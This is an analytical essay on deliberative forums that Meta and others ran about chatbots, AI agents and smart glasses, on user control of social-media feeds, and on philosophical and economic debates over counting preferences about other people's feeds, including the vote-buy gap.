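Participants became more willing to let a platform monitor, warn and educate users, but most still didn't support the harshest penalties. The percentages make the shifts look larger than they were. Support for video capture rose by 12 percentage points, but the average rating rose only from 6.8 to 7.3 out of 10, so many of the new supporters may have moved only slightly from the middle of the scale.

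This is the only forum to which Meta attributes a specific product change. Meta says the forum "played a direct role" in giving creators mute assist, a tool that automatically detects speech in public worlds. The tool is broadly consistent with participants' answers, since they supported more protection in both public and private spaces. But the forum was mainly about members-only spaces, and Meta's overview doesn't mention what the company decided about video capture, moderation courses or notices at the entrance.

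### What the chatbot forum changed

The 2023 forum asked what principles should guide how chatbots engage with people. Its clearest finding was about consent. The share of Americans who opposed letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user rose from 36 to 52 percent. At least 78 percent in every country favored letting chatbots use past conversations if they told users and let them see and delete their history.

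Some proposals dealt with effects on people other than the user. One would have let users get a chatbot's help with a relationship without the other person knowing. After the discussions, opposition ranged from 52 percent of participants in Brazil to 67 percent in Spain. This was a collective question because the chatbot would benefit one person and might deceive another.

The forum moved opinions less than Meta's announcement suggests. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer, a governance director at Meta, wrote that participants' perspectives had changed "by as much as 20.5%" on some questions. That number matches a 20.5-point rise on the knowledge quiz, from 39.5 to 60 percent, in the share of Germans who could say what a chatbot "hallucination" is. Across a whole national sample, the largest shifts of opinion on the proposals were about 16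 points.

Some of these shifts may have had little to do with the forum. American support for keeping an entertainment chatbot within its assigned personality rose from 43 to 58 percent. But the share answering "don't know" fell by almost 11 points, which could account for two-thirds of the rise. The control group also became more favorable, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Chang and colleagues compared 36 proposals in each of four countries. In 30 of the 144 comparisons, participants' opinions changed significantly more or less than the control group's. Chance alone would produce about seven such differences, so the forum did change opinions, but on most proposals the average effect was too small to detect.

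The German results need extra caution because participants and the control group already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the forum began. The largest effect, about one point out of 10, was on a proposal that chatbots should draw mainly on sources from the user's own country. Participants had started 0.7 points below the control group, and about half of the reported effect came from a fall in the control group's support. Groups that differ by chance in one survey tend to be closer in the next, so the forum probably caused only part of the effect.

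The fall in "don't know" answers still supports the case for panels. On whether a chatbot meant for amusement should be edgy and unpredictable, 19 percent of Germans had no opinion beforehand and 5 percent had none afterwards. Supporters rose from 42 to 48 percent, opponents from 22 to 23 percent, and the share in the middle from 17 to 24 percent. Many people who started without an opinion seem to have considered the question and found they were torn, which a designer would want to know.

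Broxmeyer wrote that Meta's teams had "been reviewing these findings" to help plan future work. She did not name any chatbot changes, and none can be traced to the forum.

### Agents and glasses

The 2024 forum moved on to AI agents, systems that take actions on a person's behalf. Participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey considered how proactive and personalized agents should be and how they should interact with users. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025), each country's sample deliberated separately, and 1,033 people served as controls. In one of the larger shifts, the share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose by 8 to 12 points in every country except South Africa, where it rose by one. Meta has not named a product change that followed.

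In November 2025, Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal joined Meta in a forum on AI agents with participants in India and the United States. The participants discussed how people should use agents and where agents are most valuable. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that they favored agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial decisions. The main change during the discussions was that participants became open to riskier uses if the agent had to get their approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms rather than guess them from location or language.

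No company has named a change that came from this forum either. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which were already the company's priorities. Any company can easily welcome a finding as general as "people want safeguards". A result that required one of the six companies to remove a feature it was already selling would be a harder test of whether they act on the findings.

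The glasses forum, held the same month, produced some of the largest shifts in opinion in the series. The share of Americans who opposed glasses that record unprompted rose from 55 to 73 percent. Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 63 to 80 percent (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). For public places, 68 percent wanted people to decide for themselves how to use the glasses, guided by social norms, but only 24 percent wanted no rules at all. No change to the glasses can be traced to the forum so far, though Stanford published the results only in June 2026.

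### What the sponsor controls

A panel can answer only the questions on its agenda. Meta's generative AI and governance teams chose the topics of the 2023 forum with Stanford, and Meta picked the countries. The company says it looks for subjects that are significant, difficult and broader than a single product. How a feed should rank posts would easily qualify, but apart from the climate pilot, the forums have dealt with virtual worlds, chatbots, agents and glasses. No forum has covered how much a like or a comment should count in ranking, or whether people would rather live without one of Meta's existing apps.

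Governments also limit deliberations in advance. Canning Malkin, who studies citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that officials rarely approach them with an open mind, so "a ceiling has been set" before participants are chosen. But voters can punish a government for avoiding a subject, a power that a company's users lack.

The wording of a proposal can also limit which preferences a forum measures. The glasses forum offered three options for recording: the glasses decide by themselves, the glasses ask the wearer first, or the wearer decides. After deliberation, 86 percent supported the third, "I think I should control when AI is processing my environment." All three options are written from the wearer's point of view, though the product's main drawbacks may fall on other people. Participants noticed this, and one objected that constant recording would "disrespect other people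 that may not want to be captured." None of the three proposals would have given those people a say.

A sponsor could also influence opinions through the briefings. Meta, which sponsored the 2023 forum, sells AI products and so has an interest in favorable opinions of AI. The Behavioural Insights Team wrote the forum's educational materials. In all ten national samples from 2023 to 2025, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose after deliberation, with increases ranging from 1.1 percentage points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey.

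Besides a slanted briefing, experience with chatbots could explain the increase. In 2023, the share of participants who had used one rose by between 7 and 12 points during the study, and some may have liked what they tried. Stanford's comparison of the ten samples doesn't include control groups, so it can't show how much of the increase came from the forums. Participants also moved in directions less convenient for Meta, turning against unannounced use of their data and against glasses that record by themselves. In the United States, the share who agreed that chatbots replicate the biases in their training data rose from 57 to 69 percent.

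More than 80 percent of participants in the 2022 forum thought the experts had presented different points of view in a balanced way, which offers some reassurance about the materials. But people new to a subject can't easily tell when the experts have left out an argument. A better check would be to give half the groups a briefing written by the company's critics and see whether they reached different conclusions from the other half.

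The sponsor also decides what to do with the results. When Meta launched the forums, *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (Harris, 2022) described their recommendations as "non-binding" and promised a public response explaining any actions. In the 2022 forum, 79 percent of participants said they were confident that Meta would take the results seriously. For the chatbot forum a year later, Meta made no prior agreement about how it would follow up, and some participants were confused about why it was consulting them. Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, called it "a fair question" how people could know the company was committed to using the results.

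Meta has pledged to carry out the Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. There are good reasons not to make a panel's decisions binding too, since a few hundred unelected people would be making rules for billions who haven't attended the sessions. Before the 2023 forum, a third of Americans wanted a chatbot to identify itself in every reply, and a company that followed the panel would have to explain to them why it had chosen something else.

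The company would avoid both problems by promising, before the forum, to either adopt any proposal that wins, for example, 60 percent support in every country, or publish its reasons for refusing within six months. The panel would not be writing the rules, but the company could no longer act on the findings it liked and ignore the rest.

An outside organization can also convene the panel. In October 2025, Stanford organized one on a Colorado law about automated decisions, with 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. Legislators had already written the proposals, so no company set the agenda. An independent panel on feeds could follow the same model, although it would depend on the platforms for facts about how their systems work.

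### Smaller samples

The forums have shrunk from more than 6,300 people in 2022 to 503 and 319 in the two forums of 2025, mostly because they covered fewer countries. The 2022 forum averaged about 200 participants per country, compared with 386 in 2023, 177 in 2024 and about 250 in the industry-wide forum. With 250 people, a result near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is small enough to identify a large majority but not to settle a close question. The later forums are therefore about as precise within each country as the first, but they don't measure opinion in most of the places where Meta's users live.

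Of the 16,344 people YouGov interviewed in 2023, only 9.4 percent took part. YouGov weighted the results to match each country's population by age, gender and education, but weighting can't fully correct for participants being unusually willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. The control group doesn't solve this problem either, because its members had also said they were interested.

### How often panels could meet

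Finding and training a human moderator for every group of ten would make frequent panels expensive. Stanford's software removes most of that cost. It manages the queue of speakers, intervenes when someone is uncivil and moves the group through the agenda, so a small team can run hundreds of discussions at once.

The software was a poor substitute for a moderator in some of the rooms that Democracy Technologies observed. Many participants didn't realize they could end their 45-second turns early, so the group sat in silence until the time ran out. Others kept their cameras off and said nothing despite repeated prompts. Participants in the 2025 glasses forum were mostly satisfied, and more than 90 percent agreed that the platform gave everyone a chance to take part. But 20 percent agreed that it "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions." Some may have been thinking of the prompts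 to consider opposing arguments, which are part of the method. The figure would be more worrying if a company used its own AI model to moderate a discussion of its products.

Even with automated moderation, results take months to appear. Meta announced the findings of its December 2022 forum in late June 2023, according to *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It's Turning to AI* (Ovadya, 2023). Stanford's reports on the chatbot, agent and glasses forums also appeared six or seven months after the events. A company can revise its ranking weights several times in that period, so a panel working at this pace could not review each change to a feed. It could decide the aims of those changes, including whether the site should spread videos of strangers without their consent, a question that will probably still matter in a year.

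The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that collects public views on AI, emphasizes speed more. Its Global Dialogues ask people around the world about AI in repeated rounds. It developed one round with the industry-wide forum to find out how far people would trust agents and which tradeoffs they would accept. The group's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* reports that relatively high trust in AI companies in Asia, at 31.9 percent, went with lower trust in governments, while Europe had the opposite pattern. A forum held in two countries could not have found this. Its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* presents findings from the sixth round, so the group has repeated the exercise more often than Meta has held forums on AI.

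Quick polling rounds and deliberative polls measure different things. Unless people in a quick round get a briefing and time to debate, their answers are closer to those a deliberative poll records at the start, before participants deliberate. Those answers can show that opinion has changed since the last forum, but not whether an informed public would have changed its mind too.

Stanford could cheaply find out how often panels need to meet by sending last year's participants and control group the same questionnaire again. If the participants' answers had not changed, a company could rely on a panel's judgment for a year or more. If their answers had moved back toward the control group's, the company would need to convene panels more often and would have reason to doubt that one weekend is enough to settle people's opinions.

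## The case for leaving each person to choose

Supporters of individual choice object in principle to polls, votes and panels because all three give people some say over what others see. In their view, Ruth's dislike of the supermarket video is a good reason to keep it out of her own feed but no reason to keep it out of her sister's. They believe adults should decide for themselves what to read or watch, even if some choose badly, so a wish about other people's feeds should carry no weight, however many people share it. They would still object if a panel's deliberation turned a hasty wish to interfere into a considered one, because the wish would still be about somebody else's feed.

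### Counting some people twice

In 1977, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, repeats Dworkin's example of a law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant might favor the policy because it improves his chances (a personal preference) or because he despises black people (an external one). Dworkin argued that anyone who makes decisions by adding up preferences should leave out the external ones.

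Suppose a university's shared page has room for one pinned video. Fifty students want to watch a dance clip and 40 want to watch a hymn. Another 20 would watch neither but ask for the hymn because they approve of people who sing hymns. The hymn wins by 60 to 50, although more people wanted to watch the dance clip. Dworkin called this a form of double counting, since the hymn fans benefit from their own preferences and again from those of people who favor them.

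The philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out the 20 bystanders would be undercounting, because each of them spoke only once, like everyone else. Chang partly agrees. Counting the bystanders looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that their preferences shouldn't count. Dworkin later said that he had meant "double counting" as a summary of his argument rather than as the argument itself.

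His fuller argument is about equality. Adding up preferences is attractive because it treats everyone's wishes as equally important. A wish that some people get less because of who they are conflicts with that equality, so there is no reason to count it. This is convincing when the bystanders despise dancers, but less so when they merely feel closer to hymn singers. Chang would exclude that sympathy too, because it brings favoritism into a process that is supposed to be impartial.

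Dworkin doubted that a vote could separate people's preferences about their own lives from their preferences about how others should be treated. He therefore defended rights, such as free expression, that protect individuals even when a majority would prefer otherwise. Surveys have the same problem, since someone who rates a post "bad for the world" can be expressing both a personal complaint and contempt for the person who posted it.

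### Two users and one post

The economist Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that even a little personal liberty can conflict with the Pareto principle, which holds that if everybody prefers one outcome to another, it is the better outcome. Sen starts from the idea that if you want pink walls, society should let you have them, even if most people would prefer white.

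Sen's example involves a prude, a less inhibited reader and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. It works equally well with a feed. A platform can show a crude comedy clip to Martin, to Leila or to nobody:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin | Nobody sees it | Martin sees it | Leila sees it |
| Leila | Martin sees it | Leila sees it | Nobody sees it |

Martin hates such clips, but he would rather sit through this one than know that Leila was enjoying it. Leila would like to watch it, but she would like Martin's discomfort even more. The contradiction takes three steps:

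1. "Leila sees it" and "nobody sees it" differ only in Leila's feed, so she should decide. She wants to watch, so "Leila sees it" is better.
2. "Nobody sees it" and "Martin sees it" differ only in Martin's feed. He doesn't want to watch, so "nobody sees it" is better.
3. Both of them prefer "Martin sees it" to "Leila sees it," so by the Pareto principle "Martin sees it" is better.

Each outcome is worse than one of the others, so none is best. Showing the clip to both Martin and Leila doesn't help, because Martin would hide it from his own feed and only Leila would watch it.

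Sen concluded that unanimous preferences should sometimes give way. Robert Nozick went further and argued that rights always come first, leaving collective choice to settle whatever remains. Allan Gibbard proposed letting people trade their rights. Martin could agree to watch the clip if Leila agreed not to, and both would get an outcome they preferred. Chang defends this solution because it respects Martin and Leila's own priorities. Sen objected that the deal would be hard to enforce, since Leila couldn't be sure that Martin had watched.

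The proof doesn't show which principle to give up. But the conflict disappears if the platform ignores what each user wants for the other, because then Leila watches the clip and Martin doesn't. Even Gibbard's solution does little to help people who want to control others' feeds, since everyone who gives up a right must consent. A platform can't negotiate with millions of users one by one, and it can't use a majority vote instead, because the outvoted users haven't consented.

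### Leaving out malice

John Harsanyi, an economist who thought that social decisions should add up people's preferences, left out fewer of them. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he excluded preferences based on "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice." He argued that goodwill toward one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else out of spite. He still counted spiteful people's other preferences.

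Harsanyi also set aside preferences based on factual mistakes, careless reasoning or strong passing emotions, and counted instead what the person would want if fully informed and thinking clearly. He needed a separate rule for malice because some people would still want to hurt others after careful thought.

At that time, Harsanyi still counted people's concern for others. Ruth's sympathy for the strangers in the video would count, but a viewer's pleasure in their humiliation would not. According to Chang, Harsanyi later endorsed Dworkin's exclusion of all external preferences. The earlier rule fits ordinary moral judgment better, but a platform would need to know people's motives to apply it. The survey records the same answer from a user who calls a post bad for the world because it gives dangerous medical advice and from one who calls a post bad for the world because it shows an immigrant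 family.

### When most people dislike a minority

These arguments matter in practice because a platform that follows the majority's view of what is bad for the world could hide a minority's speech. Chang discusses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which an intolerant majority dislikes the mere presence of a small group. If every preference counts, the majority's discomfort could justify removing the group. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, replied that such cases are unrealistic because nobody's prejudice is intense enough to outweigh the suffering that removal would cause. Chang answers that the prejudice doesn't have to be intense if enough people share it.

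On a large platform, many people's slight annoyance can outweigh a strong benefit to a few. Suppose 1,000 people each get 10 points of benefit from reading a small religious group's posts, for a total of 10,000. Two million other users never see the posts but are slightly annoyed that anyone does, and each loses 0.01 points. Their annoyance adds up to 20,000 points, so a system that counted it would demote the posts, even though each reader's benefit is a thousand times greater than each objector's annoyance. The group might never find out why its audience had shrunk. If each person controlled only their own feed, the readers would keep seeing the posts and the objectors' feeds would stay the same.

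### Exit, settings and independent feeds

People who want control over their own feeds can leave the platform, change its settings or use an independent ranking service. Leaving is a poor remedy for anyone in a collective trap, so recent efforts have focused on settings and these services.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on a profile of the user's behavior and interests. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ruled that Meta had made this option too hard to find and keep. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, explains that Facebook and Instagram switched people back to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app. The court said this led to "choice fatigue." Meta changed the apps for Dutch users in January 2026, but about 4 percent of those users still lacked the new controls in mid-March. An appeal court upheld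 the order that month, and Meta took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in May.

Most Dutch Instagram and Facebook users can now keep a chronological feed of posts from friends and organizations they follow, according to Bits of Freedom's *Finally, the ability to choose on Instagram and Facebook* (2026). Bits of Freedom, the campaign group that brought the legal case over these feeds, argues that people should choose where their information comes from because it shapes how they see the world. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, complained in 2026 that YouTube, by contrast, shows users who turn off profiling a blank screen instead of other recommendations.

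It is unclear how many people use these settings. In August 2025, the European Commission was still looking for outside experts to find out how often people switch to feeds without profiling, so even the main regulator lacked good figures. Fabbri asks whether users will use more control once they have it.

The social network Bluesky provides better evidence on independent services. Since 2023 it has let anyone build a feed that others can add to their app, which researchers call middleware. For *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected data on 88,302 of these feeds in January 2026. They used "likes" of a feed to estimate its subscribers, because Bluesky's public data doesn't show who has viewed or pinned one. By that measure, 39,233 feeds had no subscribers. Half of the others had three or fewer, and only 121 had more than 1,000.

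Bluesky's feeds had 1.32 million likes in total, and some people liked several, so at most about 4 percent of the 31.8 million accounts counted as active had liked any feed. Actual use could be higher, because people can use a feed without liking it. Many of those accounts may also be dormant, since only a little over a million people used Bluesky on a typical day in October 2025. Still, a few feeds have most of the audience, even though Bluesky encourages people to try different feeds.

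Some people get lasting value from an independent feed. In *Paper Skygest*, Greenwood and Garg (2026) built one that shows posts about academic papers from accounts the user follows. It averaged 1,029 users a day in its first six months. Among people who got past the consent notices in their first five visits, about half barely returned after the first week, but the rest were using it almost as often 16 weeks later. Users interacted more with posts about research after adopting the feed. They were volunteers with a specialized interest, so the result doesn't show that ordinary users would keep up the habit.

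Independent feeds are also hard to run. Most of the feed creators Zhou and colleagues interviewed relied on tools that select posts by keyword, and they worked as unpaid hobbyists. Bluesky keeps more detailed data about what people do in the app than it shares with feed creators, so they can't easily match its own recommendations.

Many creators saw their feeds as more than personal choices. Of the 24 interviewed, 20 wanted to build a community, and several enforced shared rules, such as a ban on AI-generated art. An artist who breaks that rule loses their place in that feed but can still appear in others. Reisman (2026) calls for both individual and community control of attention in *How to Think About Making AI and Social Media Pro-Human*. Feeds like these provide some of both, because people accept a group's rules by joining and can leave if they disagree.

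A setting can also have less effect than its users expect. Stray and colleagues point out that controls that do nothing may make people more satisfied, while people may not notice large effects from controls that work. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment that assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithm became more engaged and moved toward more conservative positions. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction (Science Media Centre Spain, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026). Gauthier and colleagues also found lasting effects on which accounts people followed. A chronological feed shows posts from those accounts, so people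 who turn the algorithm off may still see a feed that it helped to shape.

A company that ignores preferences about other people's feeds still needs some other way to choose the default feed. Most people will probably keep that default, and if only a small share of users change their settings, the company is choosing for nearly everyone else.

### When other people's choices change your own

The case for individual choice is convincing when one person's feed has no effect on anyone else. Leila can watch her clip without taking anything from Martin. But if Ruth leaves the app, she misses her friends' picnic, whatever she thinks about social media. Her wish for everyone to leave is partly about her own weekends. By Dworkin's definition, that part is a personal preference, because it concerns her own opportunities.

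Chang makes a similar allowance for public displays of pornography. People's objection to encountering it themselves can count, even if they have moral reasons for it, but a wish to stop others from looking at it in private does not.

Without a limit, this reply would allow every external preference to count. Martin could say that Leila's enjoyment ruins his peace of mind, which is part of his own life too. But Martin loses something only because he disapproves of what she watches, while Ruth would miss the picnic even if she had no opinion about her friends' use of the app. A survey could test for this difference by asking Ruth whether she would still want the app gone if her friends made their plans by email. If she said no, her wish was about her own life. If she said yes because she worries about teenagers, part of it was external.

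| A wish about what others use or see | The person's own stake | Does the reply rescue it? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone should leave the app, because my friends make their plans there | Social life | Yes |
| The site should stop spreading a video of me | Privacy | Yes |
| The site should spread fewer false claims about voting | Living under the elected government | Partly |
| The app should disappear because it harms other people's children | None | No, but the children's own interests count |
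| Nobody should watch crude comedy | Disapproval only | No |

The reply therefore justifies much of the counterfactual-world question. Ruth's own life would improve if the app disappeared, so counting her gain doesn't count anyone twice. But the enthusiast would personally lose just as much. A platform would have to weigh the gain against the loss, and the reply doesn't guarantee that it would decide in Ruth's favor.

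False claims about voting are a harder case because everyone lives under the elected government, so every voter has a stake in whether others are misled. But a majority could claim the same stake in any minority opinion that might change an election. That stake is a reason to care whether voters get accurate information, such as the right polling date, but not to demote an argument because most people hope it will fail.

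The reply is weaker when people are asked whether a post is good or bad for the world, because many of their answers concern only what other people see. Those answers can still be useful as evidence. When Ruth objects that someone filmed two strangers without asking, she identifies a harm that the strangers could complain about themselves. The platform could investigate her report and ask them whether they want the video removed. A thousand more reports wouldn't increase the harm, so the platform has no reason to add them up like votes.

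## Do people want different things as users and as citizens?

Treating Ruth's objection as a report about the strangers rather than her own wish assumes that people can answer in two capacities. In *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima*, a 1981 essay on environmental policy, the philosopher Mark Sagoff argued that people do this all the time, pursuing what they want for themselves as consumers and what they think is right for the community as citizens. Many economists reply that a single set of preferences can explain both kinds of behavior. Which view is right affects what a platform's survey measures and whether it makes sense to add up thousands of responses.

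### Wants and judgments

Sagoff used himself as an example. He fixed a couple of tickets, which saved him $50, and then helped vote the corrupt judge out of office. He bought drinks in disposable bottles while urging his state senator to outlaw them. He loved his car and hated the bus, but voted for candidates who promised to tax gasoline to pay for public transportation.

In his view, these were two different kinds of mental state:

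Want: Ruth prefers A to B.

Judgment: A is better than B for the community.

Ruth's want is a fact about her, and she doesn't have to defend it. Her judgment is about something other than her, and it can be mistaken, so other people can ask for her reasons. Sagoff wrote that a person is "a judge of values, not a mere haver of wants," an idea he took from Kant.

He therefore objected to settling public questions by asking what people would pay. Offering more money can't make a view correct, just as it can't make three the square root of six. He pointed out that economists argue for their own belief that policy should be efficient rather than offering to pay for it, and he thought they should let everyone else do the same. By this reasoning, a platform should ask Ruth why the supermarket video is bad, rather than how strongly she dislikes it.

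The philosopher Russell Keat (1994), in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*, agreed with much of this but thought the division was too neat. Someone may value a clean river because they enjoy looking at it, or because they think polluting it is wrong. Only the second reason is a judgment in Sagoff's sense, though the person might refuse to put a price on either. Keat also argued that consumption is something a society values, so people have to weigh it against other values when they act as citizens. A citizen deciding what a platform's feed should promote would have to consider Leila's enjoyment of crude comedy, even though it is a consumer want.

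### Nyborg's two rankings

The economist Karine Nyborg (1996), in *The Political Man and Contingent Valuation*, turned the distinction into a formal model. Contingent valuation is a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something without a market price, such as a wetland. In the model, which Nyborg's *Homo Economicus and Homo Politicus* (2000) develops further, each person can rank outcomes in two ways. In simplified form, they are:

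Personal well-being: vᵢ = v(mᵢ, g)

Ruth's view of social welfare: W = F(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ)

Here mᵢ is person i's money, g is a shared good, such as clean air, and n is the number of people. F is Ruth's way of combining everyone's well-being, as she judges it. She might give extra weight to the poor, and Martin might not.

People use one ranking when they look after their own interests and another when they take society's point of view. Nyborg's example is a politician who is supposed to vote for the public good in parliament but can buy whatever she likes at the grocery store on the way home. Surveys fall between these two cases because they ask about something everyone shares, often in terms of prices, and rarely tell people which role to take.

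The role can change the answer enormously, as can a respondent's assumption about who else will pay. Suppose a small improvement is worth b dollars to each of n people, and a respondent counts everyone equally:

| How she understands the question | The most she would pay |
|---|---|
| What is this worth to me? | b |
| What should each of us pay, if we all pay the same? | b |
| What would I give up for everyone's sake, if nobody else pays? | n × b |

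A benefit of a tenth of a cent to each of the 4.3 million people who then lived in Norway adds up to $4,300. In practice she would stop sooner, because each further dollar is harder to give up as her money runs out.

Nyborg found signs of all this in a survey by Schkade and Payne about covering waste-oil ponds to save migratory birds. The 41 percent of respondents who mentioned that nobody would have to give much if everyone did their part offered $33 on average, compared with $99 for the whole sample. Another respondent, who said money was tight, offered up to $1,000 a year.

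A platform's survey can be ambiguous in the same way even if it doesn't mention money. If it asks Ruth whether she would accept a duller feed in return for fewer hoaxes, she might imagine that only her own feed becomes duller, or that everyone's does.

### One set of preferences, two choices

The usual economic explanation needs only one ranking. A purchase changes what one person does, while a vote can change what everyone does. Take a shopper who cares a little about hens:

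Buy the cage-free eggs if b > c

Vote to ban eggs from caged hens if n × b > c

Suppose one shopper's switch to cage-free eggs is worth 2 cents to her (b), the eggs cost her an extra dollar (c), and the ban covers 1,000 shoppers (n). She won't pay a dollar for a 2-cent benefit, so she buys the cheaper eggs. But the ban gives her a $20 benefit for the same dollar, so she votes for it. If the other shoppers feel as she does, they would all rather pay the dollar together than have nobody pay it, though none of them would pay it alone.

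Ruth's wish that the app did not exist has the same structure, as do the choices of students who wanted to be paid to quit TikTok on their own but would have paid for everyone to quit. Neither is evidence that people have a separate set of preferences as citizens. Even her reaction to the supermarket video can fit. Half a million people are already laughing at the strangers, so one more viewing barely adds to their embarrassment, whereas a rule against promoting such videos could spare them most of it. Someone who cares slightly about strangers could watch the video and support the rule without contradiction.

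To test whether people have one set of preferences or separate ones as users and as citizens, researchers need cases where the two accounts predict different behavior. If people have one set, the gap between what they choose alone and what they vote for should depend on prices and on how many people the vote affects. If they have two, reminding them of their role as citizens should change their choice even when the consequences stay the same.

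### Eggs in the store and on the ballot

In November 2008, California passed Proposition 2, which set standards for the treatment of farm animals, with 63.5 percent of the vote (Thapar 2011, *Taking (Live)Stock of Animal Welfare in Agriculture*). In *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, the economist Jayson Lusk describes the result as voters outlawing eggs they routinely bought. But the voters and the buyers may have been different people. Vegans, for example, can vote to ban eggs they would never have bought, and the statewide totals don't show how many votes came from people who didn't buy those eggs.

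In *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, Paul, Lusk and two other economists (2019) therefore had the same people shop and vote, using real food and real money. Participants could choose a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper one made with conventional eggs, a snack without animal products, or nothing. They then voted on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for their group. If the ban passed, they chose again from the remaining options.

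In the control condition, about 80 percent of those who had chosen snacks with eggs from caged hens voted to ban them. The gap therefore exists within individuals. The researchers then tested several explanations for it:

- **Information.** Shoppers may not realize which eggs they are buying. The researchers found some support for this. But even when the labels were clear, the share voting for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the share of purchased snacks that were made with cage-free eggs.
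- **Wider benefits.** A ban affects more animals and people than one purchase, so support should rise with the size of the group. It didn't. The gap was larger in groups of about five than in groups of about fifty.
- **Expressive voting.** In a large group, one vote is unlikely to decide the result, so voting for what sounds right costs little. This also predicts a larger gap in larger groups, and the data went the other way.

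The group-size result is the best evidence here against the single-ranking account, which holds that group size is what separates voting from buying. However, fifty cookies contain only a few eggs, so anyone who weighed the benefit to hens would have found it tiny in either group. A statewide ban affects millions of birds. The experiment suggests that people will vote for a ban without weighing the benefit to hens, but it doesn't suggest that doing so has no influence on a real ballot.

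After the other explanations did poorly, Lusk and his coauthors were left with inconsistent preferences, the idea that people are more public-minded when they vote than when they shop. Lusk concedes that this explanation may not be intellectually satisfying. The experiment did not test it directly, for example by reminding some shoppers that they were also citizens.

One downside of the votes was that, depending on the condition, between 22 and 43 percent of the people who had bought a cookie before the ban bought nothing afterwards. Similarly, a platform's users might vote for a more worthy feed and then open the app less often.

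*Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) returns to California's ban on eggs from caged hens, combining voting data with records of egg purchases. Its model treats buying as a private decision and voting as a decision about a public good. As the model predicts, the size of the gap between how people voted and what they bought depended on the difference in egg prices and on how concern for animals varied among consumers.

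This supports the single-ranking account, but it is also consistent with Nyborg's model. Shoppers who use only their personal ranking will buy fewer cage-free eggs when the price difference grows, and that alone can widen the gap. Ballots are also secret, so researchers can't tell whether a shopper who bought the cheaper eggs voted to ban them. The cookie experiment is better on that point, but the California vote had much larger consequences.

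### A survey about deer

Curtis and McConnell, in *The citizen versus consumer hypothesis*, looked for both kinds of respondent in a single survey. They interviewed households by telephone in Maryland, where the deer population had doubled to about 300,000 in ten years. The deer were nice to look at, but they damaged gardens, crops and cars, and helped spread Lyme disease.

The interviewers asked whether people wanted the deer population to keep growing, and 512 said no. These respondents then heard a proposal to reduce it with sharpshooters or birth control, for between $15 and $125 in extra tax, and said whether they would vote for it. Finally, they considered only themselves, "and not what has happened to your friends or others," and said whether they would prefer more deer.

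Only 36 people, or 7 percent, now wanted more deer. Curtis and McConnell treated them as having shown concern for others in their first answer. On average, this group would have paid $90.60 for deer control and the other 476 people $98.30, a difference that was not statistically significant.

They concluded that the distinction made no practical difference in this case. But one group had only 36 people, and the 90 percent confidence interval for its average ran from $70 to $117, so a sizable difference in either direction remains possible. The test also missed anyone whose private and public reasons agreed. For example, a gardener who wanted fewer deer to protect her own roses and keep her neighbors safe would have given the same answer both times.

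Deer control is a poor case for finding disagreement between the two roles, because almost everyone who drives or gardens has a personal stake in it. Ruth has much less of a stake in whether strangers end up in a video.

Curtis and McConnell also argued that no survey could test the citizen hypothesis, because it is about people's motives, which can't be conclusively inferred from their answers or behavior. Someone with a separate view of social welfare can behave identically to someone with one ranking that includes concern for others. This caution is fair for Curtis and McConnell's own kind of evidence, but it's too pessimistic about experiments that keep the outcome the same and change only the participant's role.

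### Answers that cost nothing

Some answers may also not reflect stable preferences. Two economists disagreed in the same issue of a journal about contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something. Hausman (2012) called the method "hopeless," partly because people overstate what they would pay when they don't have to pay it. He also thought many respondents were "essentially inventing their answers on the fly." Carson (2012) defended the method for surveys that persuade people that their answers could influence a real policy and that they would have to pay for it.

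Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Carson had led a study for the state of Alaska that put the public's loss from the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill at about $3 billion. A rival estimate, which counted only lost recreation, was $4 million. Hausman had edited a book of research that Exxon had sponsored, presented at an earlier conference where the overall conclusion was that such surveys were unreliable.

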